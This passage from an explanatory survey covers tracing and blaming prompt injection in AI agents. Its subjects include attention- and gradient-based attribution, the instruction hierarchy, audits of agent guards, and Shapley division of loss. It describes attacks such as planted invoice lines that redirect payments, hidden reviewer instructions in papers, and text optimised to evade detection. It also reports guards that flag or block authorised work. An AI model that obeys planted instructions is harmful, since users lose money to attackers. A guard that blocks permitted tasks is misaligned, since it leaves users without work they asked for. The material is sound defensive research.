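Attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, often punctuation such as full stops. AttnTrace suggests that the model may use these tokens to collect information about the whole sentence. The weights on the other tokens are mostly noise, and a long passage has many of them. AttnTrace therefore averages the weights of only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention.

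Second, passages that push the model toward the same output split the attention between them. The weights in a head add up to one, so if m tokens have identical keys, each receives the same weight, which can be at most 1/m. Wang and colleagues proved a looser limit for keys that are only similar, and found that the highest weight on any planted token fell as they added more planted texts. To reduce this effect, AttnTrace scores a random 40% of the passages with the others absent, repeats this 30 times and averages the results. Most of these smaller inputs contain fewer planted passages to share the attention.

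The second correction weakens the case for internal signals, because AttnTrace runs the model 30 times on altered inputs, much as a removal test does. The difference is that AttnTrace measures attention in those runs instead of comparing probabilities.

The table compares the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, with each method selecting five passages. The planted instructions come from the same experiment as the earlier TracLLM results. In the other test, an attacker added five false texts to a searchable collection. Precision and recall are equal in that test because each method selects as many texts as the attacker planted.

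| Method | Planted instructions: precision | Recall | Seconds | False facts: precision and recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.04 | 9 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Plain average of attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 3 | 0.66 | 2 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
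| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

AttnTrace was the most accurate method in both tests and ran more than 15 times faster than TracLLM. Its advantage was small on planted instructions, where testing each passage on its own was nearly as accurate and took a fifth of the time, but large on false facts. AT2 did worse than the plain average on false facts, which suggests that its coefficients do not transfer to every task as well as its designers' tests implied.

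AttnTrace also worked on attacks that needed more than one passage. When two planted texts misled the model only in combination, it found 98% or 99% of them, at least about as many as TracLLM found. When an attacker split an instruction into four pieces, it found between 77% and 87% of the planted passages, and more when it could select ten passages.

Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They used an optimisation program to write planted text that would produce the wrong answer while drawing little attention. The text still drew enough for AttnTrace to rank it first in every successful attack. However, the program was designed to lower the average attention across the whole text, and AttnTrace scores only the five most attended tokens. An attacker who tried to lower the attention on those tokens might do better.

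Wang and colleagues also tested AttnTrace on a real form of manipulation. According to a Nikkei investigation, researchers from 14 universities had put hidden instructions in their papers, for instance in white or tiny type, to obtain favourable reviews from AI systems. Wang and colleagues gave one such paper to GPT-4o-mini, which strongly recommended acceptance. They then divided the paper's 18,350 words into segments of about 100 words, and AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the segment with the hidden instruction first.

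This was one paper, and the ranking doesn't establish that GPT-4o-mini would have written a harsher review without the instruction. The attention weights also came from Llama-3.1-8B, because GPT-4o-mini's aren't public. The same substitute worked well for other closed models, including GPT-5. With three planted instructions per document, the method found 92% of the planted passages behind GPT-5's wrong answers, and removing the selected passages cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. As with Gemma's scores in CausalArmor, the attention weights describe the substitute model, but the removal test was run on GPT-5 itself and confirms the result.

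### Adding gradients to attention

An attention weight shows how much of a token's value vector a head took, but not what that material did to the output. Grad-ELLM, introduced by Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, uses gradients to supply the missing part. For token i in one layer, the contribution is:

Hᵢ = max(0, Σ_c w_c λᵢ vᵢ_c)

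Here vᵢ_c is entry c of token i's value vector, and λᵢ is the weight on that token. The gradient w_c measures how much the score of the next output token would rise if entry c of the attention output rose slightly.

Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.5 each and value vectors of (2, 0) and (0, 2). If the gradient is (1, 0), only the first component of each vector affects the output. The first token contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing, although both received the same attention.

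Grad-ELLM took about 0.3 seconds for a film review on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 45 seconds for Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token at a time and measures the effect. But Grad-ELLM only approximates the model's computation. It replaces the real attention weights, which concentrate on very few tokens, with a rescaled measure of how well queries and keys match. It also sets negative contributions to zero, so a fraud warning that made the false payment less likely would not appear in the results.

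Gradients alone found only 4% of the planted passages in the first test in the table. Wang and colleagues blame noise, which is worse in long inputs. A gradient also describes only the effect of a very small change. If a planted line has already made a payment almost certain, weakening it slightly may barely change the probability, even though deleting it would stop the payment.

### Following influence through the model's own text

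Like leave-one-out scoring, attention and gradients can miss the influence of the planted line when it acts through the agent's written plan. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method designed to trace influence back through such intermediate text.

CAGE can use any method that scores the influence of earlier text on later text. It applies the method to each sentence the model generated, scoring the influence of the input and of the sentences generated before it. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to one. Then it multiplies the influences along each path back to the input and adds up the products.

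Suppose the call to the payment tool gets 0.8 of its influence from the agent's plan, 0.1 directly from the planted line and 0.1 directly from the user's request. The plan itself gets 0.7 from the planted line and 0.3 from the request. The planted line's total is then:

0.1 + (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.66

The request's total is 0.34. A method that looked only at direct influence would have given the two sources 0.1 each. For a whole response, with the direct influences in a matrix A, the totals are:

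Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Each higher power adds paths with one more intermediate step, and I is the identity matrix.

Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five scoring methods, some based on replacing text and some on gradients, and compared each combination with the same method limited to direct influence. They used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each response, they blanked out the input's sentences one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked how quickly the response's probability fell.

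CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, one of multi-step questions and one where the model had to list some of the facts in its input. The average gain was 11%. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on mathematics problems, with an average gain of 16%. The comparisons reuse the same models and examples, so they are not independent, and some of the differences were tiny. Still, the consistency is good evidence that ignoring the model's own text loses information.

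Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a structured abstraction, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. The shares it assigns add up to one because the method forces them to, even if the model would have given the same answer with an empty document. The method also assigns no share to the model's training.

### Different attention weights can give the same output

The best-known objection to reading causes from attention is mathematical. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that a head's output generally does not determine its attention weights when the input is long.

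A head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σ αⱼvⱼ. Suppose there are numbers βⱼ, not all zero, such that:

Σ βⱼvⱼ = 0 and Σ βⱼ = 0

Adding these numbers to the weights changes neither the output nor the total:

Σ (αⱼ + βⱼ)vⱼ = Σ αⱼvⱼ and Σ (αⱼ + βⱼ) = 1

If the value vectors have length dᵥ, the first condition gives dᵥ equations and the second adds one more. There is one unknown βⱼ for each of the n tokens, so when n is greater than dᵥ + 1, there are more unknowns than equations and nonzero solutions always exist. Softmax makes every original weight positive, so adding a small enough multiple of a solution keeps all the weights positive. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same output.

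Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose an attention head has one-dimensional value vectors, and three passages have the values 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) give an output of 1, and so do the weights (0.10, 0.80, 0.10). The middle passage looks unimportant in the first case and dominant in the second, but the rest of the model receives the same number.

Brunner and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model whose value vectors have length 64. They removed the part of the attention weights that could not affect the output and called the remainder "effective attention". For inputs of up to 64 tokens, effective attention matched the raw weights exactly, but the correlation fell as inputs grew longer, and an agent's input often runs to thousands of tokens. The large peaks of attention on separator tokens in BERT's middle layers disappeared from effective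 attention.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, replied that this proof leaves out how a head produces its weights. The head matches queries with keys, and the length of the keys limits which patterns it can produce. They trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each review they sampled, none of which the head could have produced. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because failing to find a usable alternative doesn't prove that none exists. The researchers conclude that the weights can still be non-unique.

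They also designed a version of the transformer with much longer value vectors. In their tests, its attention weights were unique for inputs of up to about 380 tokens, with no loss of accuracy in classifying text. This design may help someone building a new model, but an investigator has to work with the model that produced the output.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, don't change the model. They choose what is, in effect, the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that give the same output and add up to one, and call it "efficient attention". In the three-passage example, both sets of weights become (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). In tests on text classifiers with a single attention layer, substituting the efficient weights hardly changed the predictions.

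This restores uniqueness, but through a rule the researchers chose. The head in the example never gave each passage a third of its attention. Naim and Asher wrongly state that efficient weights can never be negative, which they regard as important for making the weights easy to interpret. With the same three passages, the weights (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) become roughly (0.76, 0.33, −0.09).

Anyone with access to the model can record the real attention weights. The objection is to treating a large weight as a large contribution, and Huang and Chan provide some experimental support for this objection. They kept the attention weights from the original run and changed only the content of the tokens. Several other methods then identified influential words more reliably than raw attention did, which indicates that some words receive attention without much affecting the output.

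AT2 offers a more practical answer because it doesn't assume that attention weights have any particular meaning. It learns from deletions which weights are informative. If its scores predict the effects of new deletions, they are useful even if other weights could have given the same output. But AT2 relies on the main point of the removal view, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence as the effect of removing text. It is therefore a fast way to estimate the result of a removal test.

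### What faithfulness tests can establish

Researchers call an attribution faithful if it reflects what caused the model's output. The top-k drop, the linear datamodeling score and the sentence deletions used for CAGE all test faithfulness by removing text, so a good result shows that a method predicts the effects of removal. These tests cannot show that attention or gradients reveal a cause that removal would miss, because any such disagreement would count as an error.

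The tests themselves can also mislead. Huang and Chan examined a widely used measure that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, then checks how well the model's original output is preserved. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text and so gets a better result. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on the measure, while three established gradient methods kept about 20 words and got less than 0.09.

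The researchers corrected this by rescaling each method's scores so that every method kept the same expected share of words. The methods then beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan don't settle whether this was because the model needed the surrounding words to do the task or because the methods misranked the most important words. Under the corrected measures, Grad-ELLM had the best average when the test removed high-scoring words, but no method clearly led when the test kept them.

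A few tests don't depend on deleting text. For the mathematics problems, Walker and Ewetz knew which sentences contained necessary information and which were distractors. They checked how many of the necessary sentences received a fair share of the credit, and CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. The precision and recall figures for AttnTrace likewise rely on knowing where the researchers planted text. However, these tests assume that the model used the text it was supposed to use or that an attacker wanted it to use.

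Attention and deletion can give conflicting evidence in a real case. Attention might point to the planted line in the invoice, but the false payment might still go through when the investigator deletes that line. The attention heads may have attended to the line without its affecting the payment, or a second copy of the false name, perhaps in an email, may have been enough by itself. The investigator can test the second explanation by deleting all the high-scoring passages that contain the name and checking whether the assistant still pays the false payee.

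## The view that permission decides, not influence

Deletion and attention tests can agree on which text shaped an output without showing who was at fault. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the assistant gets it from a banking tool. Removing the tool's result would stop the transfer, so the tool had a large influence. But the user chose Alice, and the tool only supplied her account number. If text in the tool's result redirects the money to Mallory, the tool's influence may be no greater than before, but the user never authorised that payment. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) open *Influence Is Not Authority*, an audit of guards for AI agents, with this example.

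On the permission view, a source is answerable for an output if it directed something it had no right to direct. The size of its influence doesn't matter, but it must have had some effect on the output. If an assistant ignored a planted instruction and paid the wrong person because it misread an invoice, whoever planted the instruction didn't cause the loss.

### The instruction hierarchy

The usual answer to that question is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared a language model to an operating system, which gives only trusted code full control of the machine. In their view, models treated every instruction as if it came from trusted code, so a sentence on a web page could override instructions from the company that built the product.

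The hierarchy ranks the system message first, then the user's messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool results last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is aligned with the higher-ranked ones, meaning it shares their goals and rules. For a deployer's car-sales assistant, a user's request to speak Spanish is aligned, but a demand to sell a car for $1 or a request to explain an unrelated piece of physics is misaligned. The model should ignore misaligned instructions where it can and otherwise refuse.

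By this definition, a web page can give an aligned instruction, such as a link inviting the reader to click for the basketball score the user wanted. In training, however, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction a model encountered while browsing or using a tool as misaligned. This made training examples simpler to produce, but it removed the distinction that matters most in the payments case, between outside text that serves the user's request and outside text that changes it.

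OpenAI later placed its "developer" role, which belongs to deployers, between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting rule formally. The ranking is system, developer, user, tool. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that would satisfy the instructions of the i-th role in that order. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response belongs to both sets

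Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Each role's instructions in turn narrow the set of acceptable responses, unless they would leave none. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the rule drops the user's request.

The payments case is harder because someone must interpret the user's request, "pay my bills", to find out whether there is a conflict for the rule to resolve. The deployer's instruction leaves only responses that pay without asking for confirmation, the user's request leaves those that pay the bills, and the planted line leaves those that pay the false payee. If paying the false payee can count as paying a bill, the sets overlap and the rule keeps the planted instruction. If "pay my bills" means paying the people to whom the user owes money, the sets don't overlap and the rule drops it.

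### What the published rules allow

OpenAI's public rules avoid part of this difficulty by giving tool results no authority of their own. The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, by OpenAI (2025), set out these levels, from highest to lowest:

| Level | Instructions at this level |
|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI's adjustable rules, including its system messages |
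| Developer | The deployer's instructions, and some defaults set by OpenAI |
| User | The user's requests, and some defaults set by OpenAI |
| Guideline | OpenAI's weakest defaults, which context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool results, files, quoted text and the model's own messages |

The company that trained the model therefore appears both at the top of the list and near the bottom. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a user's request that the model make fun of them overrides OpenAI's default against abuse.

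A source with no authority of its own can be given some. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's system lets a customer's saved preferences affect the style of the assistant's replies but not their substance. The preferences include a thank-you message at the end of each reply and any shipping discount the customer wants. The assistant should add the message and refuse the discount. Users can also give authority implicitly, such as when they ask a coding assistant to add a feature and expect it to follow the project's instruction files. Under the 2025 edition, the model was to follow such instructions if the user clearly intended them and the risk was low, and to ask first if they might be intended but could have serious side effects.

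OpenAI has since revised the document. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the edition of 29 October 2026 keeps a chain of command in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, deployers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. The edition also covers how the model should use memories and other context to understand what people want. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with an earlier edition in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the two "philosophically and practically similar".

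In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, however, OpenAI changes the emphasis, explaining that models need to understand human intentions so that they can use judgement where their instructions give no guidance. The more a model's permission depends on intentions it has to infer, the less an investigator can establish from the written instructions alone.

An investigator also needs the edition of the Model Spec on which OpenAI trained the model, because the 2025 text told each model to follow that version and ignore earlier and later ones. Even that edition describes only how the model should behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges its working models don't yet fully match the document.

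Anthropic uses the word "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic itself, operators (deployers) and users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, but Anthropic says this is not a strict hierarchy. Users have some entitlements that no operator can remove, and an operator who asks for clearly harmful behaviour loses trust. Claude should treat instructions in emails, search results and tool outputs as information. The same applies to reports from other copies of Claude working under its direction, so a planted instruction gains no authority when one copy passes it to another.

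### Who was entitled to do what in the payments case

The planted line is the clearest violation of both companies' rules. The invoice had only whatever authority the user's request gave it. Someone who says "pay my bills" presumably lets an invoice supply the amount and account details for a real debt, but it is hard to believe that they also let it redirect the money to someone they don't owe. Whoever planted the line is therefore responsible, even if the user's request scores higher on a removal test.

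The deployer's responsibility is less clear. Both sets of rules leave product decisions such as skipping confirmation to deployers, so a strict version of the permission view would not hold the deployer responsible. But a chain of command determines only whom the model should obey, and a deployer's instruction can be careless even if the model should obey it. Anthropic handles the deployer's responsibility separately, by requiring operators to accept its usage policies. In accepting them, operators take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms.

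OpenAI's 2025 edition offers another argument against the deployer. Under one of its root rules, if the origin of an instruction was unclear, the model was to lean towards asking for confirmation before a potentially harmful action. In OpenAI's example, a user tells an assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki that an attacker has altered, and the assistant should ask before it switches off two-factor authentication. Deployers can't override root rules, so an instruction never to ask could not cover a suspicious invoice. If the planted line stood out, the model should have stopped, and part of the fault moves to the developer that trained it. The model had no particular reason to ask if the line looked like any other payment detail. OpenAI also accepts that confirming every step would often be impractical, and it lets a product's design determine how much an assistant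 may do alone.

This reasoning requires knowing that the planted line had some effect, but not how much. It also depends on judgements about what the user meant and how suspicious the invoice looked, and two careful investigators could disagree on both.

### The same action with a different source

Ahad and colleagues tested whether influence scores could replace such judgements. They first checked that harmless tasks depend on outside information, using 29 consequential actions from 25 benchmark tasks. The user's request outweighed the outside text in 75% of cases when the user had supplied the necessary detail, and in 17% when the agent had to look it up. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 16 to 94 percentage points. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so the comparison couldn't show what caused the gap.

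The main experiment removed those differences. It used 24 cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace. In one version of each case, the user stated a necessary detail, such as an account number. In another, a legitimate tool returned the same detail. The action, its intended effect and the user's permission were the same in both versions. A third version changed the action to one the user hadn't authorised, such as paying Mallory.

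They used two models to score each version with the measure behind CausalArmor, the guard that compares the influence of the user's request with that of outside text. The score is the request's influence minus the tool output's, so a lower score is a stronger sign of an attack.

| Measurement | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that looked more like attacks after the detail moved to the tool | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
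| Average shift from this harmless move | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Average score of the unauthorised action, relative to the authorised action that used the tool | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Average amount by which the harmless move shifted the score further than the violation did | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Cases in which the harmless move shifted the score further | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

With Llama, the influence of the user's request fell by 0.43 on average and the tool's rose by 0.75, which together make up the shift of 1.18. Almost all of the change came from the detail that had moved. The measure captured influence correctly, because the tool was supplying more of what the agent needed. But an investigator who read the lower score as evidence of wrongdoing would have been wrong in every case.

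The comparison with real violations is less uniform. The average differences of 0.65 and 0.50 have confidence intervals of 0.45 to 0.86 and 0.18 to 0.82, so both are clearly above zero. With Gemma, however, the harmless move had the larger effect in only 14 of the 24 cases, which is close to an even split. The evidence that a harmless move always lowers the score is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it has a larger effect than a violation.

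### What happens when a guard acts on the score

At its basic setting, the guard CausalArmor flags an action when outside text has more influence on it than the user does. Using Llama's scores, it flagged 36 of 48 unauthorised actions but also 30 of 48 authorised ones. Using Gemma's, it flagged 44 and 35. Ahad and colleagues then tried every possible threshold for flagging an action. Avoiding all false alarms meant catching only 12 of the 48 unauthorised actions with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

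They also tested AgentWatcher, a monitor that finds the most influential text and uses a model to judge it against explicit rules. When the outside text agreed with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and only 4 of 24 authorised ones, separating the two much better than any threshold did. When the outside text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 24 actions of each kind, so an agent that had read a malicious instruction and correctly ignored it would still have had its action flagged. In this setup, a flag cancelled the proposed action and deleted earlier tool results.

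A separate test of AgentWatcher on 200 inputs showed a similar tradeoff. With the monitor on, the attack success rate fell from 16% to zero, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 60% to 28%.

AttriGuard, which reruns the agent on weakened text, had a different weakness, failing to separate authorised from unauthorised actions reliably in these cases. Over 240 trials of each kind, it blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a block rate 36.3 percentage points lower for unauthorised actions to one 14.6 points higher, so the data don't show that AttriGuard blocks either kind more often.

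The cause lies in the order of its checks. An action passes automatically if the second run repeats it exactly, and only mismatched actions go to a model for review. That model blocked 85% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed, compared with 66% of the authorised ones. But 57.5% of unauthorised actions had already passed automatically, compared with 29.2% of authorised ones. The audit doesn't establish why the second runs reproduced so many unauthorised actions.

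### Evidence in favour of influence

The same audit contains good evidence for the guards. Unauthorised actions scored worse on average than authorised actions with the same kind of source, so the score carries information about attacks. AttriGuard also helped when Ahad and colleagues let agents run to the end of 14 ordinary tasks. When the agent's input contained conflicting text, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of 70 runs without the guard and 2.9% with it. The confidence interval for the reduction was wide, from 4 to 43 percentage points, but excluded zero.

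The researchers had predicted that the guard would do more damage to authorised work when the outside text conflicted with the user than when it agreed, but the opposite happened. With conflicting text, agents achieved what the user had authorised in 54.3% of runs without the guard and 67.1% with it, although that rise could be chance. In 12 of the 13 runs where the guard stopped an unauthorised action, the agent went on to reach the right result. However, in all nine runs where the guard blocked an authorised action, the user did not get what they had asked for.

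A false alarm is also less serious in CausalArmor than in a guard that simply refuses, because CausalArmor cleans the outside text and lets the agent choose again. In a check of 26 harmless decisions, the rebuilt version activated 18 times and added about 2.4 seconds each time. Those delays don't show that the tasks failed. A fair defense of CausalArmor is that it uses influence to decide where to look, and a cautious guard can tolerate looking too often. That error rate would still be too high for an investigator assigning blame.

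The audit has limits. It has only 24 main cases, all constructed by the researchers. They also wrote the unauthorised actions and had the models score them, so no agent chose those actions. They did not have access to CausalArmor's code, so they rebuilt its score from the published description. In a broader check, their version let through 3.4% of attacks, compared with the 0.6% that CausalArmor's designers reported for the same agent model. The live runs used one fixed conflicting instruction, which an attacker who adapted to the guard could probably improve on.

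An investigator reading an agent's log can't treat a guard's presence or a completed task as proof that an action stayed within its permission. In the version of AttriGuard that the researchers tested, a fault sometimes made the guard skip its check after an earlier intervention. 18 of 168 consequential actions ran unchecked, and two of those produced the unauthorised result. Success at a task can also hide a violation. In 13 of the 420 live runs, the agent passed the benchmark's test although the result that the user had authorised didn't survive.

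### Permission has to be on record

Permission can differ even when the text an agent reads is identical. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, a study of agents that save notes for later sessions. An agent is allowed to update a user's profile if the user says they live in Seattle, but not if a third party says so in a document. But the agent might save the same note, "the user lives in Seattle", in both cases. The note would then have the same influence on a later action, so no removal test on that action could separate the two cases.

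Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair contained the same claim and led to the same later task, but the user stated the claim in only one. They tested seven ways of writing notes with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some notes implied more authority than the original source had. Most notes left out the unauthorised claim, but about two-thirds of those that kept it dropped the limits on its use. Models that received notes without those limits took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases.

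The remedy was to have the software find the message that best supported each note and save a label based on who had sent it. In a test of the whole process, these labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. The labels followed a ranking that the researchers had fixed in advance, with direct statements from the user at the top and tool results at the bottom. Real permission is more specific than this ranking. Zhan and colleagues point out that a calendar can show that an hour is free without showing that the user wants to book it.

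The main weakness of the permission view is that somebody has to write the rules on who may direct what, whereas anyone with access to a model can repeat a removal test. So far, developers have written the best-known rules and put themselves at the top. OpenAI can also revise its rules, the *Model Spec*, when it chooses. A deployer in a dispute with OpenAI over a harmful output would have reason to object if the *Model Spec* alone decided the matter.

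### A test that could settle the dispute

An experiment could show whether an influence score can stand in for a judgement about permission, but not whether blame ought to follow permission, because that depends on what people should have to answer for. According to Ahad and colleagues, broader claims would require larger samples of natural tasks, more kinds of tools, attackers who adapt their text, and other versions of the guards.

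A decisive version would also independently vary the source of each detail and the user's permission within the same tasks, and let the agents choose their own actions. People who hadn't seen the scores would decide beforehand what each user had authorised. The researchers would compare CausalArmor's original code, a check of permission alone, and a combination of the two. If one threshold on the influence score separated authorised from unauthorised actions wherever the details came from, the permission view would lose its strongest experimental support. If adding the score to the permission check didn't improve the results, guards could omit it.

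The test should include requests like "pay my bills", where important choices depend on outside documents. If the people labelling those cases couldn't agree on what the user had authorised, there would be no correct answer against which to judge a permission check.

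## The view that no unique division into shares exists

The permission view can identify the party that broke a rule, but it doesn't show how to divide a loss. An insurer settling the payments case might want to know what percentage of the money to recover from the deployer. On the fourth view, no measurement of the model can supply that percentage, because several sources produced the payment jointly and more than one rule for splitting a joint effect is reasonable.

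An investigator with access to the model can measure the sources' effects by finding how likely the payment is under every combination of them. The difficulty is in turning those measurements into one number per source.

### Three rules for the same payment

Suppose an investigator tests the payments assistant with every combination of the deployer's instruction to skip confirmation, the user's request and the planted line. In this invented example, the probability that the assistant pays the false payee is:

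| Sources present | Probability of the false payment |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 |
| User's request and planted line | 0.3 |
| Deployer's instruction and planted line | 0.2 |
| Any other combination | 0 |

The leave-one-out score, here in probabilities instead of logarithms, is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for the deployer, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for the user and 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 for the planted line. These scores add up to 2.2, although the probability to be explained is only 0.9, because the rule counts a joint effect in full for every source that contributed to it.

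The investigator could instead test each source alone by adding it to an empty input. All three scores would then be zero, because no source can produce the payment without another.

The Shapley value is a compromise between these two rules. It comes from game theory, where it divides the gains from cooperation among the players. The investigator adds the sources one at a time, records how much each raises the probability, and averages the results over every possible order:

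| Order of adding | Deployer | User | Planted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer, user, planted line | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Deployer, planted line, user | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| User, deployer, planted line | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| User, planted line, deployer | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Planted line, deployer, user | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Planted line, user, deployer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Average (total ÷ 6) | 0.233 | 0.283 | 0.383 |

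The averages add up to 0.9, so they look like proper shares. A mathematical argument also supports them. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), which applies the same rule to the documents behind a summary, notes that only this rule, the Shapley value, satisfies four standard conditions. The shares must add up to the whole, sources that always contribute equally must get equal shares, a source that never contributes must get nothing, and the shares for two separate outcomes must add up to the shares for both together.

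The Shapley value is unique only for people who accept all four conditions. The Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, gives equal weight to every combination of the other sources. In the payments case it gives 0.2, 0.25 and 0.35. These add up to 0.8, so the rule breaks the first condition, but it summarizes the measurements just as accurately.

A second way of calculating the Shapley value shows where the convention enters. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, divide credit among language-model agents that work together. They first separate the outcome into joint terms, each belonging to a particular group, and then divide each term equally among the group's members. In the payments case, the user's request and the planted line have a joint term of 0.3, and the deployer's instruction and the planted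 line have one of 0.2. The remaining 0.4 appears only when all three are present. The deployer's share is therefore:

0.2/2 + 0.4/3 = 0.233

The measurements establish that 0.4 of the probability needed all three sources. They contain no evidence that each source deserves a third of it.

### Scale and baseline

Even investigators who agree on the Shapley value can get different shares, for example if one uses probabilities and another uses log-probabilities, as most of the removal methods do. Suppose "never" in the first table means a probability of 0.001, since the logarithm of zero is infinite. The planted line's share of the total is then about 43% on the probability scale and 60% on the log scale, while the deployer's share falls from 26% to 18%. The joint term for all three sources also changes sign, from 0.4 to −4.2. Together, the three sources have a larger effect on the probability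 than the pairs would suggest, but a smaller effect on the log-probability, because either pair already produces most of the increase from 0.001 on the log scale.

The investigator also has to decide what it means for a source to be absent. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider a collision in snow between two self-driving cars, neither of which braked. If both had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so they would still have crashed with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Mu and Najib treat that 0.12 as unavoidable and divide only the remaining 0.88. They assign 0.64 to the first car and 0.24 to the second, because the first was more likely to stop if it braked.

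In the payments case, the baseline for the deployer could be no instruction about confirmation or an instruction that follows good practice. The first table uses no instruction, deleting the one to skip confirmation. Suppose the investigator instead replaces it with an instruction always to ask for confirmation, and this stops every false payment. The user's request and the planted line then produce no false payments unless the deployer's original instruction is present, and the Shapley values become 0.333 for the deployer, 0.233 for the user and 0.333 for the planted line. Changing the baseline has made the deployer's share equal to the attacker's for the same incident.

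### A second planted invoice

Now suppose the attacker planted two identical invoices, either of which was enough to mislead the assistant. This is overdetermination, in which each of two or more causes is enough to produce the outcome. With the deployer's instruction and the user's request unchanged, the probability of payment is 0.9 if one or both invoices are present and 0 if neither is.

| Rule | First copy | Second copy | Total |
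|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each copy added without the other | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Leave-one-out scoring assigns no share to either invoice, since the assistant still pays when only one is removed. Under the Shapley value, whichever copy is added first gets 0.9 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 0.45. Each copy's degree of responsibility, explained below, is 1/2 because one change, deleting the other copy, would make it decisive.

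The Shapley value depends on where the investigator draws the boundaries between sources, although it looks sensible here. The next table includes the deployer and the user in the calculation again. In its last row, the attacker has split the instruction into two halves that work only together.

| What the attacker planted | Deployer | User | Attacker's text in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 0.233 | 0.283 | 0.383 |
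| Two copies, either one enough | 0.300 | 0.367 | 0.233 |
| Two halves, both necessary | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.533 |

With all the sources present, the probability is 0.9 in every row. Yet an attacker who sends the same invoice twice ends up with a smaller share than the deployer or the user. *Fair Document Valuation* presents this penalty for repetition as an advantage because it aims to reward people who write something new. But an investigator who divided blame this way would assign less of it to an attacker who made the attack more reliable by repeating the invoice.

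A supplier of training data can collect a larger payment by splitting its contribution among several names. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this a "shell company attack" in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. In an example from *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026), one of two equal suppliers adopts a second name and raises its share from a half to two-thirds. The paper also proves that no payment rule can both give every reported name its exact Shapley value and remove the gain from inventing names.

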